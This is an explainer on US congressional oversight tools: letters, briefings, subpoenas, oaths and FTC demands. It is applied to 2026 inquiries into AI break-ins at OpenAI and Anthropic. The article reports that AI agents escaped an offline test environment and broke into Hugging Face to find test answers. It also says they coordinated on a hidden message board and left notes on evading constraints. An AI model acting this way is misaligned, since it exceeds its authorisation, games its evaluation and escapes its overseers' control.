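# Congressional subpoena power and how letters to AI companies lead to hearings on their safety practices

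## What Congress can ask of a company, and who does the asking

A committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena ordering a private person or a company to testify or hand over documents. Anyone who defies a subpoena without a valid legal ground risks prosecution. Members of Congress who want answers from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually start by writing letters, asking for briefings and inviting executives to hearings, all of which a company may decline.

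In August 2026 nineteen House Democrats asked for more than that. Their letter to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called for immediate public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

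None of the nineteen signatories could make the executives come, because members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Stanciuc's headline named Johnson as the only person who could make it happen. That is fair as a description of the politics but imprecise about procedure, since committees issue subpoenas, and the signatories themselves urged Johnson to work with "the committees of jurisdiction".

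### Chambers, committees and the people who run them

The House of Representatives and the Senate each investigate under their own rules, so a company can satisfy a House committee and still face questions from a Senate one. The two chambers seldom coordinate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, House and Senate committees work together mainly after perceived policy disasters or major clashes with the executive branch.

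Committees do most of the investigating. Each is a group of members that covers a field such as banking or homeland security. Most committees have subcommittees, which cover part of that field and answer to the parent committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2017) put the total at more than 200 committees and subcommittees, and a later edition counted 104 subcommittees in the House alone in November 2025.

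House and Senate rules define each committee's jurisdiction by broad subject, so several committees can often claim the same matter. For example, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security took up the Hugging Face break-in as a cybersecurity matter, but the House committees on commerce or on science could plausibly have claimed it too. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform has the widest remit, because its rules let it investigate any matter at any time, even one that belongs to another committee. In the Senate, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has traditionally had a similarly broad remit. It grew out of Harry Truman's inquiry into fraud and mismanagement in the war programme.

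The party with more seats in a chamber is the majority, and the other is the minority. A committee's chair, who leads it, comes from the majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee System in the U.S. Congress*, chairs usually control the agenda, the timing of any action, the conduct of meetings and most of the committee's money. A majority of the members can call a meeting without the chair's agreement, but the minority does not have enough votes to do so alone. The minority's leader on the committee is the ranking member, usually the minority member who has served there longest.

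Two letters from August 2026 show why the chair's signature matters. Delia Ramirez, who co-led the letter to Johnson, is the ranking member of the Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity. A week earlier, Ramirez and the subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, had jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to that request either. But Ogles set the subcommittee's agenda, so a company that ignored the chair risked a hearing.

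The party leaders rank above the committees. The whole House elects the Speaker when a new Congress opens, and the Speaker leads the majority party and largely controls what reaches the floor, the chamber's full meeting. The Senate majority leader has less control. OpenStax's *House and Senate Organizations*, a textbook chapter, explains that the leader speaks for the majority but does not run the floor alone, because senators can prolong debate and most business needs sixty votes to overcome the delay. Both the Speaker and the majority leader can pressure a committee chair, but neither office has its own subpoena power.

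### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A private meeting is Congress's weakest tool and need not leave a public record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met privately with Johnson in June 2026, and Johnson called the meeting productive, according to Stanciuc. A briefing is more structured. The company's staff explain a particular matter to members or their aides, generally in private. Ogles and Ramirez wanted their briefing to cover how OpenAI's models got around the safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner.

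A letter of inquiry is a written request from one or more members for answers or documents. The recipient has no legal duty to reply and may answer only part of it. Rep. Greg Casar and other members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Both companies sent some information, but Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had left out the logs the members had asked for.

A committee or subcommittee can invite a witness to appear at a hearing, which is a formal session. Under House rules, hearings are public unless the committee closes one for a listed reason, such as national security. The chair decides whether to put the witness under oath.

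Committees also question people in private, through transcribed interviews and depositions. A transcribed interview is voluntary and normally not under oath, and a court reporter takes down every word. Staff of the House January 6 Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the Capitol, opened one by telling the witness, "You're not under oath today." A deposition is also transcribed, but the witness testifies under oath and can be subpoenaed to attend. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Discretion in Obtaining Witness Testimony* (2023) explains that under House deposition rules, a member or committee lawyer asks the questions, the majority and minority get equal time, and the witness may bring a private lawyer.

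A subpoena is a formal order that a committee can use to bring a witness to a hearing or deposition, or to obtain documents without testimony. If a witness defies a valid subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold the witness in contempt of Congress, which can lead to criminal prosecution.

| Instrument | Who can use it | Must the recipient comply? | Oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Any member | No | No |
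| Briefing | Any member or committee | No | No |
| Letter of inquiry | Any member, group of members or committee | No | No |
| Invitation to a hearing | A committee or subcommittee, in practice its chair | No | If the chair requires it |
| Transcribed interview | A committee, in practice its chair | No | Normally not |
| Deposition | In the House, the chair of any standing committee except Rules; in the Senate, committees with deposition authority | Yes, if a subpoena orders it | Yes |
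| Subpoena | A committee by majority vote, or its chair where committee rules allow | Yes, barring a valid legal objection | For depositions, yes; for hearings, if the chair requires it; for documents, no |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate, usually on a committee's recommendation | This is the sanction for refusing | Does not apply |

The call for chief executives to testify "under oath" conflates the oath, which makes lying perjury, with the subpoena, which makes failing to appear an offence. The table separates the two. An executive can accept an invitation and still take an oath, which would have given Casar and colleagues everything they asked for without a subpoena. Unsworn witnesses are not free to lie either. *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, warns that congressional investigators routinely remind people in transcribed interviews of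 the federal statute against false statements. The oath therefore adds less than it seems to. A voluntary witness remains free to decline a question or leave the room.

That freedom is valuable enough for the parties to fight over it. In May 2026 the Republicans on the House Oversight Committee let Pam Bondi, the former attorney general, give a transcribed interview, although the committee had subpoenaed her for a deposition. Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that this had become a "purely voluntary proceeding", as The Hill (2026) reported.

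The committee can soften its demand in this way, but a witness cannot insist on it. Hunter Biden, the son of President Joe Biden, refused a deposition in December 2023 and offered to testify in public because he feared selective leaks. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the offer was unlikely to excuse a refusal, because the committee chooses between a deposition and a hearing. A subpoenaed AI executive would be in the same position, whether they preferred to testify in public or in private.

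Committees usually take these steps in order, and slowly. On 7 April 2025 the House Judiciary Committee asked Thomas Windom, a former federal prosecutor, for a voluntary transcribed interview. Windom came on 12 June and declined to answer numerous questions. The committee issued a subpoena on 21 July, and its lawyers deposed him on 30 September, according to the committee's published transcript. Nearly six months passed between the first request and sworn testimony, even though the committee's chair wanted him as a witness and could subpoena him. The later steps also affect the earlier ones, because requests for transcribed interviews nearly always come from chairs, with the unspoken understanding that a subpoena may follow a refusal, according to the Wiley note.

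### Why Congress questions private companies at all

The Constitution doesn't mention a power to investigate. Courts have treated it as part of Congress's power to make laws, and they require each inquiry to have a "legislative purpose", meaning a link to possible lawmaking. A committee will therefore always say that it is gathering information for legislation. Most of the *Congressional Oversight Manual* concerns federal agencies, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the manual's lessons generally apply to private companies too.

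Congress also holds hearings to inform the public. Woodrow Wilson, later president, argued in 1885 that the "informing function" of Congress mattered even more than its legislative one. Members can also use a hearing to put public pressure on a company without passing a law. The company may change its testing practices because its chief executive would rather not defend the old ones on television. This depends on the company caring about its public image, and nothing binds it to a promise made under pressure once attention moves on.

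In 1984, political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on others to report problems and then responds. The August letters closely fit the fire-alarm pattern, except that the companies under scrutiny had raised the alarm themselves. Members were reacting to what OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose, and had little independent means of knowing what else to ask about.

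A congressional inquiry differs from a regulator's or a prosecutor's in its purpose and possible outcomes. A regulator investigates whether a company has broken an existing rule, and can seek penalties or order it to change its conduct. A prosecutor investigates whether someone has committed a crime, and can bring charges. A committee can do none of this, but it can hold hearings, publish a report, propose a bill, or pass its findings to people who have those powers. The Windom case ended in November 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee (2025) referred Windom to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute.

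A committee has more room than either of the others to investigate conduct that no law covers, since a gap in the law is a reason for Congress to consider filling it. A prosecutor who finds such a gap has to stop. Casar and colleagues asked for testimony on what regulation would prevent a repeat of the break-ins, which a prosecutor would not need to ask. Companies have reason to be wary of this breadth, because judges have generally been reluctant to restrict what a committee does with the information it obtains. An answer given to help write a bill may become public, and regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can then read it.

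### Who holds the majority

Republicans control both chambers until the current Congress ends, so the August signatories had to petition a Republican Speaker. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. The new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker with 251 of 262 votes, and he needs 218 on the House floor, according to *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker* (Solender, 2026). Chuck Schumer, who has just survived a challenge for the Democratic leadership, will lead the Senate majority, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats will then chair the committees in both chambers, with Republicans as ranking members.

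## What a letter to an AI company can achieve

Between 31 July and 10 September 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six letters about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have ignored them all. It replied to the first letter from Rep. Greg Casar a week late and referred him to reports that were already public. The letters still put precise questions on the public record, and the replies showed which of them OpenAI and Anthropic preferred not to answer.

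### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their guardrails lowered, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Instead of solving the test, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an autonomous AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own, according to the letter to OpenAI that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published.

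*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a timeline based on the fuller account OpenAI published on 26 August. Agents began posting on an unauthorised message board on 12 May and got onto the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both in late May but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing in July, and the agents soon restarted their message board. They found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July.

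METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated with access from OpenAI. Casar (2026) recounted in a second letter to OpenAI that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic and an outside evaluator, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the test set-up. The models therefore had a live internet connection even though they had been told they were offline, according to the letter to Anthropic that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published.

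Casar and the other signatories knew much less than this when they wrote on 10 August. Their letter described one agent that was loose on the internet for a little over four days.

### The parts of a letter

The most important part of a letter is who signed it, because that determines what the sender can do next. Twenty-nine House Democrats signed Casar's letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the one to Anthropic. The number of signatures showed how far concern had spread within the party but added no legal force, since none of the 29 chaired a committee.

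A chair will usually state that authority in the letter. In August 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Meta's chief executive about chatbots that had "sensual" exchanges with children. He wrote that a Senate subcommittee on crime, "which I chair, will commence an investigation", according to his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025). A month later, after a hearing, he demanded documents from Meta, OpenAI and three other companies, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, but he signed only as "Member of Congress" and claimed no committee's backing.

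Numbered questions make it harder for a company to answer a specific worry with a general reassurance. Casar's first question to OpenAI had eight parts, ranging from when the test began to what data the models had kept. Numbering also makes unanswered questions easy to spot. Anthropic skipped the fourth question, about whether anybody had warned it of the risk, so Casar (2026) cited the number in a second letter and asked again.

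OpenAI received 23 questions and Anthropic received 17, many of them near copies of OpenAI's. The subheading of *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) wrongly attributed 23 questions to the two letters together.

Requests for documents are more demanding than questions because a company can word its answers to suit itself, whereas an internal message from June is already written. Casar asked both companies to publicly release their logs, the detailed records of what the models did.

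Investigators often also ask a company to preserve documents, so that nobody deletes relevant messages while the two sides argue about access. The request is not binding in itself, but a company that deletes files after receiving one will find it hard to claim the deletion was accidental. Casar did not include this request in either August letter, which is odd given how much he wanted the logs.

A deadline has no legal effect either, but it gives the sender a date on which to complain. Publishing the letter gives that complaint an audience, although it also encourages the company to write its reply for the press. Casar's office released the August letters on the day he sent them. Ogles and Ramirez, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, dated their briefing request Friday 31 July and announced it the following Monday.

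Their letter was also the mildest of the summer, though a chair such as Ogles does not need to write harshly. It was two pages long, with no numbered questions and no fixed date, and Ogles and Ramirez wrote that they looked forward to "working with industry" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

Three senators wrote in September: Hawley, and the Democrats Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

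| Date (2026) | From | To | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles (chair) and Ramirez (ranking member) | OpenAI | A briefing | As soon as possible |
| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House Democrats | OpenAI | Public logs and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 10 August | Casar and 21 other House Democrats | Anthropic | Public logs and answers to 17 questions | 24 August |
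| 2 September | Casar alone, in two letters | OpenAI and Anthropic | The missing answers, and future findings | 15 September |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | OpenAI | Answers to seven questions | 24 September |
| 9 September | Hawley (subcommittee chair) | OpenAI | Documents and answers to 16 questions | 1 October |
| 10 September | Van Hollen | OpenAI | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies, and an explanation of a new model's risks | Access immediately |

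### When a false answer is a crime

A company can decline to answer a letter, but answering falsely can be a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, prohibits knowingly lying to the federal government about something material, or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. In 2018 Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen pleaded guilty under this section to lying in a letter to the House and Senate intelligence committees about plans for a Trump tower in Moscow.

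It matters that Cohen had written to committees, because Section 1001 covers only some statements to Congress. It covers administrative matters, such as payment claims and legally required filings, and any "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. A member who writes on their own account lacks that authority. A lie to Hawley, who announced an investigation as a subcommittee chair, would therefore probably be a crime under Section 1001, while the same lie to Casar probably would not.

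Section 1505 punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an inquiry by either chamber or one of its committees, with up to five years in prison, as Section 1001 does for its offences. Congress has defined "corruptly" to include making misleading statements, or destroying or withholding documents, for an improper purpose. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989) a federal appeals court held that a committee's investigation could qualify as such an inquiry even though the committee had never voted to authorise it. But neither section is much help to a member acting alone.

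Neither section obliges a company to answer, and openly refusing a voluntary request is not normally an offence. A misleading partial answer can be more dangerous than none. Lawyers therefore have good reason to reply with material the company has already checked and published, since any new claim could turn out to be wrong. This makes a letter a poor way to learn anything a company has not already decided to disclose.

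### Casar's questions and the two replies

In their letter to Speaker Johnson, Casar and colleagues wanted the public to hear from independent experts as well as the chief executives, and they raised job losses along with the break-ins. The letter contained no questions and was far less technical than the two letters to the companies.

After Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, Casar asked OpenAI to describe every case in which a model had left "instructions, notes, code, or other artifacts" for later models to find. He also asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had gone beyond what it was authorised to do, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

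Casar's most thoroughly researched question was about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity. It did not apply certain safeguards from the framework because, it said, the model could not act independently for long periods. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for this ability. Casar asked how OpenAI would comply with the framework now that its models had plainly shown they could act independently for long periods.

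Casar's hardest question for Anthropic was about evidence. The company had classed its three break-ins as operational failures rather than alignment failures, meaning that the test set-up was at fault and not the models' aims. It argued that the models had wrongly believed the internet connection was simulated, and the published support for this seemed to be the models' written reasoning. But Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. Casar asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way, for example by examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the tests with changes. If not, "what makes a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification?"

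This is a good question, and a company would find it hard to answer with a press statement. It also shows that a minority member with capable staff can do serious investigative work without any formal power, though the member may not get an answer.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. OpenAI replied on 31 August, five days after publishing its technical report. Rep. Casar called both replies insufficient and complained that neither company had released its logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), which linked to both replies.

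In its reply, OpenAI referred Casar to a conference presentation from 6 August, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood assessments, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar quoted only one passage from the reply itself, a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". He wrote that OpenAI did not describe these activities or say how many there were. OpenAI's August report had already dated the first unauthorised internet access to May, so even the footnote seems to have added little.

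Anthropic wrote more about how its models had behaved. According to Casar, it described how its Mythos 5 model had worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also described follow-up experiments, including reruns and tests of what the models believed, which partly answered the question about evidence. Casar complained that it gave very little information about the results. Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three break-ins. Casar said nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

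Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered, mostly counts, raw records and promises. OpenAI had published a basic timeline, but it had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or how it had classified the models under its own framework. It also had not released the exact instructions and scoring rules that it gave the models, or named any government agency with which it had shared information. Anthropic left out its own count of unauthorised actions. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar still wanted to know which period and models they covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that it had found every incident.

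Some of these omissions are easier to justify than others. Casar asked both companies to "guarantee" that nothing similar would happen again, and no careful engineer would promise that. Publishing the logs could expose unpatched software flaws or details of other companies that the models had attacked. A count of known incidents would carry much less of that risk. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had incomplete records, or may not have wanted to publish an embarrassing number, and a letter gives Casar no way to find out which.

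The companies became more open in late August, but it is hard to attribute this to the letters. OpenAI published its technical report two days after Casar's deadline, and on 31 August Anthropic committed to an independent review by METR. Both companies were also under pressure from the press, from the hacked organisations and from each other. Casar used the rivalry between them in his second letter to Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable runs until METR had finished. He also asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's, and for a date.

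The companies had reasons to answer even a minority member. Silence would have looked bad after such public failures, and with an election less than three months away, many of the signatories stood to be in the majority by January.

### The senators' letters in September

Hawley's letter was the most serious for OpenAI, because he was a Republican subcommittee chair and Republicans controlled the Senate. His subcommittee oversees disaster management, an unlikely area for an AI inquiry, and its power to subpoena depends on its parent committee's rules. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, according to *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He also accused the company of having "redacted many important details" from its August report. The letter was dated 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces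 US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*.

Besides asking the 16 questions, Hawley requested internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). This goes further than Casar's request in one respect, because internal messages could show what executives knew and when, while logs would show what the models did. Hawley also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" No document could settle that question, which reads as an argument for legislation.

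Blumenthal's letter, from the same day, was about the outside investigation. If OpenAI had limited what METR and Redwood could see, it could not rely on their findings as an independent check. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published seven questions, including whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested and whether they had seen complete logs. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had provided data on a single week, while Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. Letters from members of Congress are not sworn evidence either, and these two differ on a point that affects how much the investigators could have missed.

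Blumenthal also had newer material than Casar. Researchers had just found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned of this and why it had not disclosed it. He also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board.

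On 3 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model that it described as "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked why it had done so only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter of 10 September, Van Hollen also asked OpenAI to explain the risks around Astra's monitoring, its ability to carry out cyberattacks and the validity of its tests, according to *美国参议员致信OpenAI* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian).

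Van Hollen's main request, though, was for OpenAI's Sam Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This is sensible because a senator's office has few people who could interpret thousands of pages of model logs. Agency staff could test a company's claims instead of reading about them. But OpenAI could refuse, and one senator cannot order an agency to do the work.

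In response to Hawley and Van Hollen, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had carried out "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. Hawley had written to complain about that report. No written reply to any of the three senators appears to be public.

### The 2024 letters

OpenAI had been through a smaller round of this two years earlier. In May 2024 it dissolved its team for controlling superhuman AI, and former employees revealed that its exit agreements had barred them from criticising the company. On 22 July Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to OpenAI, asking for answers by 13 August. They asked whether it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, as CryptoSlate reported in *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. They also asked about the exit agreements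 and whether the government could test OpenAI's next major model before release.

Two more letters followed in August. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long record of defending whistleblowers, asked for copies of OpenAI's staff agreements because he feared they discouraged employees from reporting problems to regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked how the company protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest.

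Altman responded publicly to the Schatz letter on 1 August 2024, writing that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. The original promise, from July 2023, was to spend 20% of the computing power OpenAI had then secured on controlling superhuman AI. Company-wide safety work is a much broader category and can include a lot that a developer would do anyway. The senators got their commitment, but it was easier to keep than the original and outsiders could not check it.

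The change to the exit agreements is clearer, but it cannot be credited to the letters. OpenAI had already told former employees in May that it would not enforce the terms against criticism, after the news site Vox exposed them. The letters' effect on government testing is harder to judge. In late August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before release. Altman had mentioned the coming arrangement in his message of 1 August, so the talks were probably under way before the senators' letter arrived. The letter may have sped up the arrangement or simply given Altman an occasion to announce it.

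The more lasting use of a letter may be to support legislation, because a company's evasive answer or silence becomes evidence that voluntary disclosure is not enough. Grassley went on to introduce a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. In September 2026, Blumenthal used his letter to argue for mandatory independent audits under his own bill.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

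Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, then sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages on 14 October 2026. Such a demand is much harder to refuse than Casar's letter to OpenAI, which was seven pages long, including three filled with signatures. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

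A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena. Before filing a lawsuit, the FTC can use one to make a company hand over documents, answer questions in writing or send someone to testify. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks being held in contempt.

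The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, much as Casar had. It also wanted marketing materials and privacy policies, because its power extends to practices that are unfair to consumers or deceive them. A developer whose model evades its monitoring has not obviously broken consumer protection law, but it might have if it told customers that the model was under firm control. Much of what Casar asked, such as whether the companies would keep pursuing AI that improves itself, has no clear place in a consumer protection case.

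Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify. This would be similar to what House Democrats had asked of Johnson in August, except that FTC investigators normally question witnesses in private. The Trump administration's allies would also run the inquiry. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which had just announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately.

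OpenAI's tone was more accommodating this time. A spokesperson said the company would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to KLVI's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. The company had good reason to be careful, because anything it volunteers to a member of Congress could be used in a similar case.

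The public may never see what the FTC collects, because federal law keeps most material from civil investigative demands confidential. After notifying the company, the FTC may give the material to either chamber of Congress or to a committee or subcommittee, but the law does not provide for giving it to a member acting alone. A committee could therefore ask the FTC for records that OpenAI and Anthropic refused to give Casar.

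## How a request becomes a hearing

Josh Hawley could schedule a hearing himself because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 September 2026 and held a hearing on rogue AI agents three weeks later. He invited Sam Altman but did not subpoena him, and Altman declined. Greg Casar and eighteen other House Democrats had asked in August for open hearings with AI chief executives, but no House committee appears to have held one.

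### From the chair's decision to the witness table

Before a chair schedules a hearing, the committee must decide what information it needs, what points it wants to communicate, and whether a hearing is the best way to do both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). These aims can conflict because a chair who wants to make a point will look for witnesses who can make it, and a company executive may not be one of them.

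The chair then invites witnesses by letter. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's Claude model for espionage. The committee's chair and two subcommittee chairs signed the letter, which gave the hearing's title, date and room. They asked Amodei to confirm within a week and named a staff member to call about scheduling. They did not mention any consequence for refusing.

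Committee and company staff settle the remaining details in private. The company usually wants to know who else is testifying, what members plan to ask, and whether it can send someone other than the chief executive. Committee staff sometimes meet witnesses beforehand to answer questions and explain procedure, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its guidance on Senate witnesses. The company has some bargaining power because a voluntary witness can still withdraw.

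The two chambers have similar rules for what follows, although the House leaves less to its committees.

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | At least one week, except for the Rules Committee | At least one week, except for the Appropriations and Budget committees |
| Shorter notice | If the chair and ranking member agree there is good cause, or the committee votes for it | If the committee finds good cause |
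| Written testimony | In advance, as far as practicable | At least one day before, except for Appropriations; committees usually ask for one to three days |
| Who can administer the oath | The chair, or a member the chair designates | Any senator |
| Members who must be present for testimony | At least two | Usually one, though committees can require more |
| Time for questions | Five minutes per member in the first round | No limit across the chamber; some committees set five minutes |

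The notice period protects the public and other members more than the witness. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes a week's notice of a hearing's date, place and subject, but no equivalent deadline for inviting witnesses. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Hawley's invitation reached Altman on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing. Amodei had three weeks' notice. Five days is little time to prepare a chief executive for questions about an attack involving hundreds of agents, though OpenAI had had Hawley's written questions since early September.

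A company can say the most in its written testimony, because committees seldom limit the length. Witnesses then summarise it aloud, often in five minutes. In its statement for the December 2025 hearing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025), Google explained how its own team constantly attacks its Gemini model with automated prompts to find weaknesses. Because the company chooses what to include, such a statement is mainly useful for giving members and their staff something specific to question.

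Neither chamber requires every witness to take an oath. Most Senate committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings about legislation but do so more often at investigative hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service. House committees can set their own practice within the chamber's rules. Andy Ogles, who chaired the December 2025 hearing, cited a committee rule when he asked all four witnesses to swear to tell the truth.

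Members then take turns asking questions, usually alternating between the parties in order of seniority. Staff often draft the questions. After the hearing, members can send further questions in writing, for example to ask for a figure the witness did not have at the hearing, but the company's lawyers again control the wording of the answers. Committees often publish these answers with the transcript. Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days.

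### What the oath adds

A witness commits perjury under Section 1621 of the federal criminal code by wilfully making a material statement under oath that they do not believe to be true. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 1001 usually sets the same maximum for an unsworn lie told in a committee investigation. The oath makes more difference at a hearing that is not part of an investigation or review, because Section 1001 may not apply there.

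A prosecutor also has to prove that the committee was properly assembled. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union official who had denied being a Communist. The trial judge had not required the jury to find that enough committee members were present when the official testified. Both chambers now let committees take testimony with very few members present, which makes this defence harder to use.

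Witnesses can generally give evasive answers without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which arose from a bankruptcy hearing, the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. The questioner has to press for a clear answer, which is difficult in five minutes. If an executive says that the company "takes safety very seriously," for example, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the statement false.

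People are rarely prosecuted for lying to Congress. P.J. Meitl's *The Perjury Paradox* (2007) counted only six people convicted of perjury or related offences for doing so since the 1940s. In 2012 a jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens of lying to a House committee about drug use, four years after the committee's leaders asked for an investigation.

A civil lawsuit may be the larger danger for an AI company. If an executive testifies under oath that nobody knew about a problem until July, and an email from June shows otherwise, the people suing the company can use the transcript against it.

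### How a request fails

Many requests fail because no chair takes them up. House Democrats sent their letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, who in September played down his own role and said he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). A chair who ignored the request therefore had little reason to expect pressure from the Speaker.

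A company can also accept the invitation but send someone more junior. The House Homeland Security Committee invited three chief executives to its December 2025 hearing: Amodei, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud and Eddy Zervigon of the security firm Quantum Xchange, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). Only Zervigon, whose company was by far the smallest, attended himself. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering.

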